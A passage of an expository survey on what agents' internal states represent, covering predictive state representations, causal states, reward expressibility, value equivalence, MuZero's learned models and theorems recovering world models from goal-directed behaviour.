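The chance that a reset would show a 1 keeps falling towards 0.2 as the floats continue. No fixed window always gives the right chance, because once floats fill the window, it no longer shows how many there were. A belief over the five positions always gives the right chance, and so does a linear PSR with five tests. If the update can be nonlinear, two predictions are enough: the chance that a reset would show a 1 now, and the chance that it would after one more float. Together they identify the system's row in the table.

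The paper's main theorem is that any environment with a finite POMDP model has a linear PSR with no more tests than the smallest such model has states. The proof uses a search that builds longer tests by adding one action and observation at a time to the front of the tests already found. It keeps a longer test only if its predictions are not a weighted sum of the predictions of the tests already kept. For *n* hidden states, the search finds at most *n* tests, each at most *n* steps long. The search requires the POMDP, so the theorem shows that a small PSR exists, not that an agent could learn it from experience. Littman and colleagues thought learning might be easier with predictions than with hidden states, but left that to future work.

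They also set rewards aside, because they were interested in "only predicting the system, not controlling it".

### Causal states

A predictive state describes a history with numbers. Causal states, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, are instead the coarsest groups of histories that preserve every prediction about the future. Two histories share a causal state exactly when their rows in the table are identical.

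A system can have a small PSR and infinitely many causal states. In the two-state process, a run of 1s raises *q* from 0.55 to 0.684, 0.722 and so on towards 0.733, without repeating a value. Each of these histories has its own row and so its own causal state, but one number is enough to distinguish them.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so a predictor can update its causal state without storing anything else. It may still need to store more information than the past and the future share. Predicting the two flashing lamps as well as possible takes two bits of memory, but their past and future share only about 1.06 bits, because each lamp's last colour doesn't always predict its next one correctly.

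### Hidden states that no observation can separate

Suppose we split B into two copies, B1 and B2. Each emits a 1 with probability 0.2, moves to A with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays where it is. When the process leaves A, it goes to B1. The belief state now has three entries, two of which can vary freely, where before only one could. The predictions haven't changed, because every test has the same probability from B1 as from B2. The split only duplicates one of the rows mixed to form the table, so the table's rank is still two.

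Unlike B1 and B2, which no test can tell apart, some states only look alike at the moment. A program can be in different states while its window looks the same, and the next click will then have different effects. Such states have different predictions for the test "click, then see the result". *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) points out that an agent unsure of a program's state can click around to find out, but a world model simulating the program has to predict the result of whatever click it is given. The world model must therefore keep track of earlier clicks or represent its uncertainty about them.

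Work on predictive states often assumes that such copies don't exist. In *Predictive-State Decoders*, Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017) trained recurrent networks' internal states to predict the next few observations alongside their main task. This improved performance in all five reinforcement learning settings they tried. They describe the key assumption behind PSRs as a one-to-one match between beliefs about the hidden state and beliefs about future observations. The split breaks this assumption, because many different beliefs then match the same predictions.

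For a forecaster, this is an advantage, because the copies are clutter. They can matter to an agent with a reward. Suppose the agent has three actions:

- "Wait" does nothing.
- "Flip" moves the process from B1 to B2, or from B2 to B1, and does nothing in A.
- "Claim" wins 1 point in B1, loses 1 point in B2 and scores 0 in A. It doesn't affect the process.

The agent sees the symbols but never its score. A flip takes effect after the symbol appears and before the process makes its random move. At the start, the process is equally likely to be in A or B1. The agent either waits or flips, and sees a 0:

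| History | Belief in A | Belief in B1 | Belief in B2 | Chance that the next symbol is a 1 | Expected score for claiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait, 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| flip, 0 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.39 | −0.69 |

Every test has the same probability after both histories, so the histories have the same predictive state and belong to the same causal state. But the agent should claim after the first and not after the second. An agent that stored only its predictions could not tell which history it had been through.

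A summary for choosing actions is usually coarser than one for predicting, as with the gambler who ignores lamp B. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) applies the same idea to a receiver that needs only to choose an action. The idea holds when the payoff depends on what is being predicted. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), an agent that does well on a wide enough range of bets on test outcomes must keep the predictive distinctions in its memory. The score for claiming, however, depends on something that no test reveals, so an agent that claims well needs a distinction that a minimal predictor drops.

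### Rewards that predictions cannot express

*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives a condition under which a linear PSR can express a POMDP's rewards. Each core test has a list of probabilities, one from each hidden state, and each action has a list of rewards, one for each hidden state. The PSR can express the rewards if every action's reward list is a weighted sum of the core tests' probability lists.

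The tiger problem meets this condition. With the states in the order "tiger left, tiger right", the lists for hearing "left" and hearing "right" are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). The rewards for opening the right-hand door are (10, −100), which is about 33.6 times the first list minus 123.6 times the second. An agent that knows only the chances of hearing each sound can therefore work out the expected reward for opening the door. At even odds, the expected reward is −45, as before.

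The rewards for claiming cannot be written as a weighted sum of the lists for the core tests. In the order A, B1, B2, the lists for "1" and "0" are (0.9, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.8). The last two numbers are equal in any weighted sum of these lists, but the rewards for claiming are (0, 1, −1). The closest weighted sum is (0, 0, 0), so an agent that planned with this approximation would see no difference between claiming and waiting.

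The condition is always sufficient, but not always necessary. Suppose there is no flip action, the two copies B1 and B2 are equally likely at the start, and the process enters them equally often. The belief then always gives them equal probability, so the expected score for claiming is zero after every history, and the PSR's prediction is correct even though it fails the condition. Baisero and Amato's proof that the condition is necessary assumes only that every hidden state is reachable. The proof also requires that beliefs vary enough across histories to reveal the error, as they do when the agent can flip.

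Nonlinear functions of the predictions don't solve the problem in general. Baisero and Amato imagine an environment where the agent always gets the same observation. Every test that contains only this observation has probability one, so the predictive state never changes. But the agent's actions may still move the environment between states with very different rewards.

A more natural case is a corridor of five cells. The agent earns a point for picking up a load at the left end, if it isn't already carrying one, and another for dropping it at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, but not whether it has a load. It can infer this from its past, since it is loaded if it visited the left end more recently than the right. Whether it is loaded has no effect on anything it will see. The POMDP therefore has ten states, while the PSR has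 rank five because it merges each cell's loaded and unloaded states. The best linear approximation of the reward gives half a point for every step at either end, loaded or not, so an agent planning with it does best by walking to one end and staying there.

Baisero and Amato checked 63 standard problems and found that 8 failed their condition. They solved 6 of these and scored each policy on the true task, over 1,000 runs of 100 steps each. The results for four of them were:

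| Problem | Random actions | Best policy under the PSR's approximate rewards | Best policy under the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| load/unload | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| heaven/hell | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| paint | −4.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| parr | 4.3 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

In the corridor, planning with the approximate rewards did worse than acting at random. In the parr problem, however, the PSR's policy came close to the best, and in line4-2goals all the policies scored the same.

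One remedy is to let the agent observe its rewards, so that they become part of the tests. The models in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) similarly predict rewards only where the environment's text reports them, as some games report the score. But observing the reward changes the problem. If the agent in the split example saw its score after claiming, it would learn something about which copy it was in. A designer may also be able to supply rewards during training but not when the agent is in use.

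Baisero and Amato propose adding expected rewards to the state, without showing the agent any actual rewards. In the split example, the state would hold the chance of a 1, the chance of a 0 and the expected score for claiming. Together these determine the full belief, including the shares of B1 and B2. The state never needs more entries than there are hidden states, and policies based on it scored as well as the POMDP's in all six problems.

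The same issue arises for neural networks that learn by predicting. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes one family of these networks, joint embedding predictive architectures, as neural versions of PSRs. They predict a compressed representation of future data instead of the data itself. Huang argues that what they learn can be sufficient for optimal control, even though they learn it without rewards. Baisero and Amato's examples limit any such guarantee to rewards that the learned state can express.

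### Are facts just predictions?

One reading of these results is that a fact about the world is just a set of predictions about possible tests, so a complete predictive state leaves nothing out. The other is that some facts make no difference to any prediction, so a predictive state omits them.

Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, defends the first view. Ring argues that the statement "my keys are in my pocket" means the same as the prediction that I would feel them if I put my hand in my pocket, and that all knowledge works this way. The predictions concern what could happen, so it doesn't matter if I never reach into my pocket. To show how far this can go, Ring describes an imaginary agent that starts with simple sensors and builds twelve layers of predictions, the highest of which correspond roughly to walls, rooms and floor plans.

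The split example is the best argument for this view. We could have divided B into three copies, or a thousand, without changing the table of histories and tests. No experience could favour one number of copies over another, so it is hard to see what fact there could be about how many there are. The score for claiming may not change this. If someone eventually sees the score, there is a test that separates the copies. Otherwise, the difference between B1 and B2 exists only in the designer's description of the task.

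The corridor example gives the best argument for the second view. Whether the agent is carrying a load doesn't seem to depend on how we describe it, because its history settles whether it picked one up. The load is missing from its predictions only because the corridor has no scales. If someone installed scales, the loaded and unloaded states would immediately have different predictions, though nothing about the load would have changed. So which facts appear in a predictive state depends on the equipment available to the agent. *Epistemic Memory* (2025) makes the related point that the distinctions a robot can establish depend on the sensors available to it, and may change when it moves or gets new ones.

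Ring claims that knowledge reduces to predictions about the agent's own stream of sensations and actions. A defender of the first view can reply that weighing the agent is a possible test even if nobody ever installs scales. This is reasonable for facts in general, but Ring's claim is narrower, and readings from scales the agent doesn't have are not part of its stream. Counting them preserves the idea that facts are predictions, but only by including predictions the agent could never learn from experience.

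Others question whether predictions amount to knowledge even when a test is available. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) calls this unclear, and *Making Meaning* (Kearney and Oxton, 2019) argues that a prediction about one's own sensations is too particular to have meaning by itself. It suggests that an agent could gain generality by using its predictions to build a model of its environment. This objection is about what predictions mean, and would apply even if no two hidden states were copies of each other.

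For a trained model, only tests whose results appear in its training data matter. A network that learns only to predict the symbols in the split example gains nothing by separating B1 from B2, and one that learns only to predict what the agent sees in the corridor gains nothing by tracking the load. Questions about the load, or about whether a diamond is in a vault when the camera would show the same picture either way, ask for distinctions that the network's training never required. The network may have kept those distinctions anyway.

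## Agents trained on a single reward

An agent that learns only to earn one reward can ignore anything that never affects that reward, even something it can observe directly. What it can ignore also depends on whether it has to evaluate every possible plan or only act well.

### A maze with two corridors

A simple case is a maze where the only reward is for reaching a goal. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best achievable value of a cell is then γ^*d*, where *d* is the number of steps to the goal and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

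Suppose the maze has an upper and a lower corridor, each three cells long, and both open onto the goal at their eastern end. The agent can see which cell it is in. It can go east, go west, or cross to the matching cell in the other corridor. If the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the optimal values in either corridor are:

| Steps to the goal | Value of the cell | Value of going east | Value of going west | Value of crossing |
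|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

The agent can merge the six cells into three without losing any of these values. However, cells at equal distances from the goal can't always be merged. If another corridor reached the goal from the east, its cells would have the same values at the same distances, but the agent would have to go west from them.

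The values don't always show where an action leads. Crossing from a cell two steps away is worth 0.729, or 0.9 × 0.81, so it must lead to a cell that is also two steps away. But the table alone doesn't show whether that is the matching cell in the other corridor or the same cell.

This ambiguity depends on cells having equal values. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world where nothing happens by chance, almost any single reward function avoids such ties. Adding a small random amount to each cell's reward would be enough to break them. Anyone with the exact values, the rewards and the policy could then work out where every action leads. But no method is guaranteed to work once errors in the values reach half the smallest gap between two cells' values.

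Chance makes the problem harder, because different gambles can have the same average. An action that leads to a cell worth 0.5 has the same value as one that leads equally often to cells worth 0 and 1. Letcher and colleagues show that for some random worlds, no single reward is enough to determine the dynamics, even if the values of every policy at every discount factor are known. Training on enough different goals can remove the ambiguity.

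### Value equivalence

The true maze and an imaginary one where crossing does nothing are two different models with the same optimal values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this relation precise. Their definition uses one step of lookahead. Given a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a number to each state, a model computes

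(*T*_π *v*)(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s′*)],

where π chooses the action *a* and the model supplies the reward and the next state *s′*. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in the sets, at every state.

If the only function is the table's list of cell values, the two mazes are value equivalent for every policy. If we add a function that is 1 in the upper corridor and 0 in the lower one, the mazes are no longer value equivalent for every policy, because crossing between corridors changes this function's value only in the true maze. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it, and that only the true model remains when all policies and functions are included.

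They also give an upper bound on the dimension of the set of equivalent models. If the rewards are known, the bound is *n*(*nA* − *mk*) for *n* states, *A* actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions. The maze has seven states, including the goal, and three actions. With three independent policies, each new function lowers the bound by 21, from 147 with no functions to 0 with seven.

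Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should use that capacity on a value-equivalent model, meaning one that gives the right values. They prove that the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when the agent could have represented one that was.

A later version of the idea, *proper* value equivalence, drops the functions and requires only that each policy have the same long-run value in both models. Whether two models are equivalent can then depend heavily on which policies are compared. For example, the policy "cross if you are in the lower corridor, and go east if you are in the upper one" is worth 0.729 in the true maze when the agent starts in the lower corridor two steps from the goal. In the imaginary maze it is worth 0, because the agent keeps trying to cross and never moves. So a model can have all the right optimal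 values for a reward and still be badly wrong about another policy under the same reward.

### From observations to actions

Value equivalence is a way to compare models, but we can also compare summaries by what they preserve. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders summaries this way for fully observable environments. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends part of that ordering to summaries of histories in partially observable environments.

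One important level in the ordering is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same expected reward from both, and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. Matching cells in the two corridors are bisimilar. Ni and colleagues identify this with the two conditions for an information state, that a summary must predict the reward and its own next value. Applied to the six cells outside the goal, the levels are:

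| What the summary preserves | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| What the agent will observe, and its rewards | 6 |
| Rewards and the summary's own next value (bisimulation) | 3 |
| The optimal value of each action | 3 |
| The best action | 1 |

A summary that meets the requirement in one row also meets those below it, but not necessarily those above. The middle rows agree in this maze, but they can differ. Suppose one state gives a reward of 9 now and another gives a reward of 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, both have a value of 9, so a summary that preserves only optimal values can merge them, but they are not bisimilar because their immediate rewards differ. The last row needs only one group because going east is always best. In a partially observable problem, knowing the best action may not be enough to update the summary, as the tiger problem showed.

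One can find groups of bisimilar states by splitting larger groups, much as Shalizi and Crutchfield found causal states. Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022), in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, start with all states in one group and separate those with different immediate rewards. They then repeatedly split the groups according to how often an agent starting in each state would visit each existing group. In their example of a four-by-four grid with rewards in the last column, this leaves four groups, one for each column.

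The finer grouping of states helps when the task changes. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) distinguishes summaries that predict the values of one policy from summaries that predict rewards after any sequence of actions. The second kind does not depend on a policy, so an agent can reuse it in a task with different rewards and transitions, as long as the same states can still be grouped together.

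Ni and colleagues also show that a summary which gives the optimal values and predicts its own next state must contain the expected rewards. The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of what follows. For example, going east from two steps away is worth 0.81, and the discounted value of what follows is 0.9 × 0.9, also 0.81, so the immediate reward is zero. Their theorem doesn't apply to an agent trained on values and rewards without a loss for predicting its own next state. They list the kind of summary learned by one such agent, MuZero, as "unknown".

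### How MuZero learns its model

MuZero is a game-playing system from DeepMind that plans with a model it learns for itself. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

- The representation function turns the observations so far into an internal state, which is a list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state.
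- The prediction function takes an internal state and returns a value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action.

To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible action sequences. It observes the real game only at the root of the tree, and the dynamics function generates every later state.

During training, MuZero encodes a position from a recorded game and feeds the next five actions through the dynamics function. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the one received, the predicted value with the later outcome, and the predicted policy with the one the search produced. The loss never compares the internal state with the board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

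This was enough to match AlphaZero, an earlier system whose search used the true rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and to set a record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's search with the true rules, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulated sequences per move.

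### Testing MuZero's predictions

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A perfectly trained model would therefore be value equivalent for the policies it was trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how close real training comes to this.

They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, all in versions without randomness. They then gave each learned model a starting state and a sequence of actions, and compared its predicted total reward with the real environment's.

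For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over a few steps but grew steadily over longer sequences, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. He et al. conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

To test other behaviour, they ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four actions in the other two, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three environments, the less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

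Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents later learned, at least in the pole and spacecraft tasks. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, since it can't find a better policy with a model that gives that policy the wrong value.

MuZero's search normally favours actions that its learned policy considers likely. Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance and estimated values by simulating random play instead of using the value network. In the pole task, planning with the learned model still worked to some extent, but much worse than planning with the true rules. In the other two tasks, it failed completely. The policy's guidance made the search more accurate partly by keeping it to action sequences that the model predicted well. This may also explain why the learned model could match perfect rules in Go, where the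 policy guided the search throughout.

These results fit the example of the two mazes. MuZero's training data contains little about actions its policy rarely takes, so the model's errors about them barely increase the loss. But the example doesn't explain the model's errors on MuZero's own policy, because the loss penalized those and training didn't fully eliminate them.

### Decoding MuZero's internal states

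In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's internal states back into boards and screens, to investigate what they represent. They studied two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games.

In the board games, the decoded positions were accurate after a few imagined moves and blurry after twenty. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared sooner. Unlike the original MuZero, these agents were also trained on the decoder's loss, which pushed their internal states to preserve the picture. Clear decoded boards therefore don't show that training on reward, value and policy alone would preserve the board.

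In one Gomoku search, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, which could not happen in a real game. The decoded board is blurry, but the predicted value still favours Black. Over 500 games, the value predictions stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves after the game had ended. The model kept track of who had won but did not correctly represent that the game was over.

In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball, even from an internal state computed directly from the screen. That state almost certainly contained information about where the ball was, because the agent used it to choose its moves and averaged 359 points in a game that consists of hitting the ball with a paddle. The decoder probably left the ball out because it covers so few pixels that omitting it barely affected the loss.

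Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model because its search averages many value estimates, so some errors cancel out. This effect has limits, since with thousands of simulations per move, performance fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, though it kept improving in Go.

### What recurrent agents remember

MuZero was designed mainly for games where the current board or a few recent frames show most of what matters. When an observation leaves out something important, an agent needs memory, and we can compare what it remembers with the correct belief.

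Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, made this comparison for several kinds of recurrent network. They trained the networks to estimate the value of each action from the history, without showing them a belief. The tasks were T-shaped mazes, where the agent must remember a cue from the start of a corridor until it reaches the junction, and Mountain Hike, which has a continuous state. Lambrechts and colleagues computed the belief exactly in the mazes and approximated it in Mountain Hike with a large set of sample states.

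They then estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and the belief, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. During training, the memory's information about the parts of the belief that mattered for control increased, while its information about irrelevant parts decreased. Networks with more of the relevant information tended to receive more reward.

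The rise alone doesn't show that the networks computed a belief, because a stored copy of the history would carry at least as much information. Inferring a computed belief from it would be the readout fallacy. The fall is harder to explain by a stored copy, because a complete record would also preserve the irrelevant parts. It suggests that these networks discarded some, though not necessarily all, of the information that the reward didn't require.

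### Hidden states as value gradients

More recently, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) proposed in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a recurrent agent may not need the whole relevant belief. They argue that when an agent controls a physical system whose state changes continuously, such as a robot, its memory needs to hold only the gradient of the value function. This gradient measures how much the expected future cost would change if each part of the state were slightly different.

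Suppose an agent moves along a line. Pushing with force *u* moves it at speed *u* and incurs a penalty of *u*²/2. If moving right increases its future penalty by λ per unit of distance, the agent should choose *u* = −λ, which minimises *u*²/2 + λ*u*. If λ is 3, it should push left with a force of 3, wherever it is on the line. This is an instance of Pontryagin's minimum principle, a result from control theory in which λ is called the co-state.

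The gradient of future cost, λ, can contain less information than the state. If future cost equals the distance to a target, λ is 1 everywhere to the target's right, so the agent's distance can't be determined from λ. In a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, however, λ is the estimated state multiplied by a fixed matrix. When that matrix is invertible, as it is in Leeftink and colleagues' derivation, the estimated state can be recovered from λ.

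To test whether agents learn these gradients, Leeftink and colleagues used a two-variable model of a nerve cell's electrical activity. The agent had to bring the model to rest while observing only part of its state. They computed 500 optimal trajectories and the correct gradients along them, trained six kinds of recurrent network with ten random starts each, and fitted a linear probe to each network's memory.

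A probe might recover the gradient well just because the memory tracks the state, so they also fitted a linear map from the true state to the gradient. It explained 87% of the gradient's variance on the optimal trajectories. They recalculated this baseline for the states that each trained agent visited:

| Network | Variance in the gradient explained, reward only | Difference from the baseline | Variance in the state explained, reward only | Variance in the gradient explained, with gradient training |
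|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 73% | −14 points | 81% | 93% |
| GRU | 87% | +0.3 | 93% | 95% |
| minGRU | 89% | +2.4 | 96% | 92% |
| minLSTM | 86% | +0.3 | 95% | 92% |
| LRU | 87% | +0.8 | 95% | 87% |
| S6 | 91% | +4.9 | 96% | 92% |

With reward training alone, only S6 was clearly above the baseline. When Leeftink and colleagues added a loss that trained the agent's memory to match value gradients from a second network, every type except LRU was clearly above the baseline (last column). In separate tests on two simulated humanoid robots, the extra loss also increased the rewards of all three types of network they tried, so ordinary reward training had not produced the best use of memory.

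The baseline covers only linear readouts. In this task the correct gradient is a function of the state, so if a probe can recover most of the state from an agent's memory, that memory also contains most of the information needed to compute the gradient. The results show that reward training rarely made the gradient easier for a linear probe to read than state tracking would explain. Only one of the gradient's two components directly affects the best action here, so an agent could choose well without making the other easy to read.

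The good state tracking in the nerve-cell model is a useful later check on Lambrechts and colleagues' finding that reward training builds up relevant information. But both of the model's variables matter for control, so the result is little evidence about whether agents discard irrelevant variables.

### Not required, or not there

An agent trained on a single reward may encode distinctions that the reward doesn't require.

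In the two-corridor maze, the agent provably doesn't need to know which corridor it is in. But if its input shows red walls in one corridor and blue walls in the other, the reward doesn't penalise it for keeping the colour. The colour may survive because the network's early layers pass it along, or because removing it would take extra training that brings no extra reward. Such information fell during training in Lambrechts and colleagues' networks, which shows that training can remove these distinctions, but not that it always will.

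A network also doesn't necessarily learn everything it is trained to learn. MuZero is trained to predict accurate values under its own policy, but He and colleagues found errors in those values too. Kim's survey of world models places MuZero among those that keep only the information they need to compute values. That fairly describes its objective, but not how well a trained copy meets it or what else the copy has kept.

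Kim does insist on testing prediction and control separately, and warns against treating a successful probe or a realistic predicted video as evidence that an agent can plan. His recommended tests for control include training a controller on the frozen learned state and planning towards rare rewards. In the maze, a test of control would measure whether the agent reaches the goal quickly, and a test of prediction would measure whether it can predict which corridor it will be in after crossing. An agent with only the three merged states could pass the first test perfectly and do no better than chance on the second.

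## Agents trained on many goals: recovering a world model from behaviour

An agent with one goal can ignore anything that never affects that goal. Each additional goal can make another distinction matter, so an agent with enough goals may be able to ignore very little. Recent theorems make this precise by showing how an outsider could work out the rules of an environment from a capable agent's choices.

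### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

The proof concerns a single step, in which a regulator receives an input from a system and responds. The system's state and the response together determine an outcome. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the regulator aims to minimise the outcome's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For example, a regulator might heat a greenhouse, cool it or do nothing, depending on the weather. It succeeds perfectly if the greenhouse always ends at the same temperature, even if that temperature kills the plants.

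Conant and Ashby show that the simplest of the best regulators gives one definite response to each state. This rule ("heat when it is cold, cool when it is hot") is their "model" of the system. In reinforcement learning it would be called a policy, and it doesn't predict the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count. If the greenhouse were perfectly insulated, a regulator that never did anything would be a "model" of the weather. John Wentworth, quoted in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that the claim that a good regulator must model its system is false if modelling means reconstructing the system's variables or structure.

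### A theorem about goals

Richens and colleagues prove a result closer to the slogan. Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes directly, and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of these transition probabilities with limited error.

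The agent receives a goal rather than a fixed reward. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of these, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal is a set of sequential goals, and the agent succeeds if it achieves any of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine through a series of steps or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. To choose well, it has to compare the chance of a successful repair with the chance of finding an engineer.

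The theorem assumes that for every composite goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best chance is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.54. The agent must also be deterministic, but the theorem assumes nothing about its design, its training or the rationality of its preferences. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

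|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot tries to grasp a cup, and we want to know its chance of success, P. We give it a composite goal with two options:

- Turn left first, then try to grasp the cup ten times, with at most *k* successes.
- Turn right first, then try to grasp the cup ten times, with more than *k* successes.

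The robot's first action reveals which option it has chosen. We can stop there, without waiting for it to touch the cup.

After the first action, an agent that follows its chosen option can't influence the number of successes. It has to keep returning to the starting state and trying again. There is no deadline, so it can always get back eventually. The best achievable chance for each option therefore depends only on P and *k*. If P is 0.3, the chances are:

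| *k* | At most *k* successes in ten | More than *k* successes in ten | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | turn right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | turn right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | turn left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | turn left |

As we raise *k* from zero, a perfect agent switches from right to left at *k* = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because turning left at *k* = 2 would give it at most a 0.38 chance of success, and it needs at least 0.9 × 0.62, or 0.56. An agent with δ = 0.4 needs only 0.37, so it could switch at 2 or at 3, and our estimate would be 0.2 or 0.3.

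More tries give a more precise estimate. Each try adds two sub-goals, one for returning and acting and one for the outcome, and the first action adds one more, so 50 tries make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the theorem limits the error to about 0.07 at this depth and to about 0.02 at depth 1001 (500 tries). The actual error can be well below this limit. For 50 tries, the theorem allows the switch to fall anywhere from 12 to 18, but an agent with δ = 0.1 would have to switch at 15, which gives the exact answer.

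Long goals can compensate for poor performance. At depth 1001, even the behaviour of an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best chance of success reveals P = 0.3 to within 0.065. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, then at the same depth and with δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0015, so the agent may behave as if the event never happened.

The transition probabilities also leave out some facts about causes. Suppose two lamps always change together, and the first one controls the second. The transition probabilities could be the same if the second controlled the first. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve every goal in such an environment without knowing which lamp controls the other. The agent would need to know this to adapt if someone cut the wire between the lamps.

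### Which agents does the theorem cover?

A world model can't be recovered from the behaviour of an agent that looks only one step ahead. If every goal is to reach some set of states at the very next step, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's behaviour then puts no limit on any single transition probability. Whatever actions the agent chooses, they would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, and there the chance of reaching a given state could be anything from 0 to 1.

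Agents that plan further ahead may still not meet the theorem's standard. Few trained agents could guarantee good performance on every goal of depth 101, including odd ones such as grasping a cup at most 14 times in 50. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof uses only a small set of goals, about one for each value of *k*. But the proof needs such a set for each transition, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state.

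They also tested agents that violate the assumption, in a random environment of that size. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every one of them failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with these average errors:

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
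|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Beyond depth 50, longer questions barely help, but giving the agent more experience helps a lot. This suggests that most of the remaining error is in what the agent has learned. These agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that questioning can recover a model that is known to be there. It doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit model would develop one.

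### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of the theorem's assumptions. The first was that the agent never randomises. An agent that randomises might turn left 70% of the time, so the procedure looks for the value of *k* at which turning left becomes the more likely choice. This works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that answered every question by tossing a fair coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for 50 tries and 0.03 for 500.

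Cifuentes also extended the result to agents that can't observe the state directly, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals in the proof require very little skill. After its first action, the agent can act at random, since it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action often enough. It only needs to know which option is more likely to succeed, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. If slow success counted for less, acting at random would no longer be good enough, and Cifuentes notes that the result might then fail.

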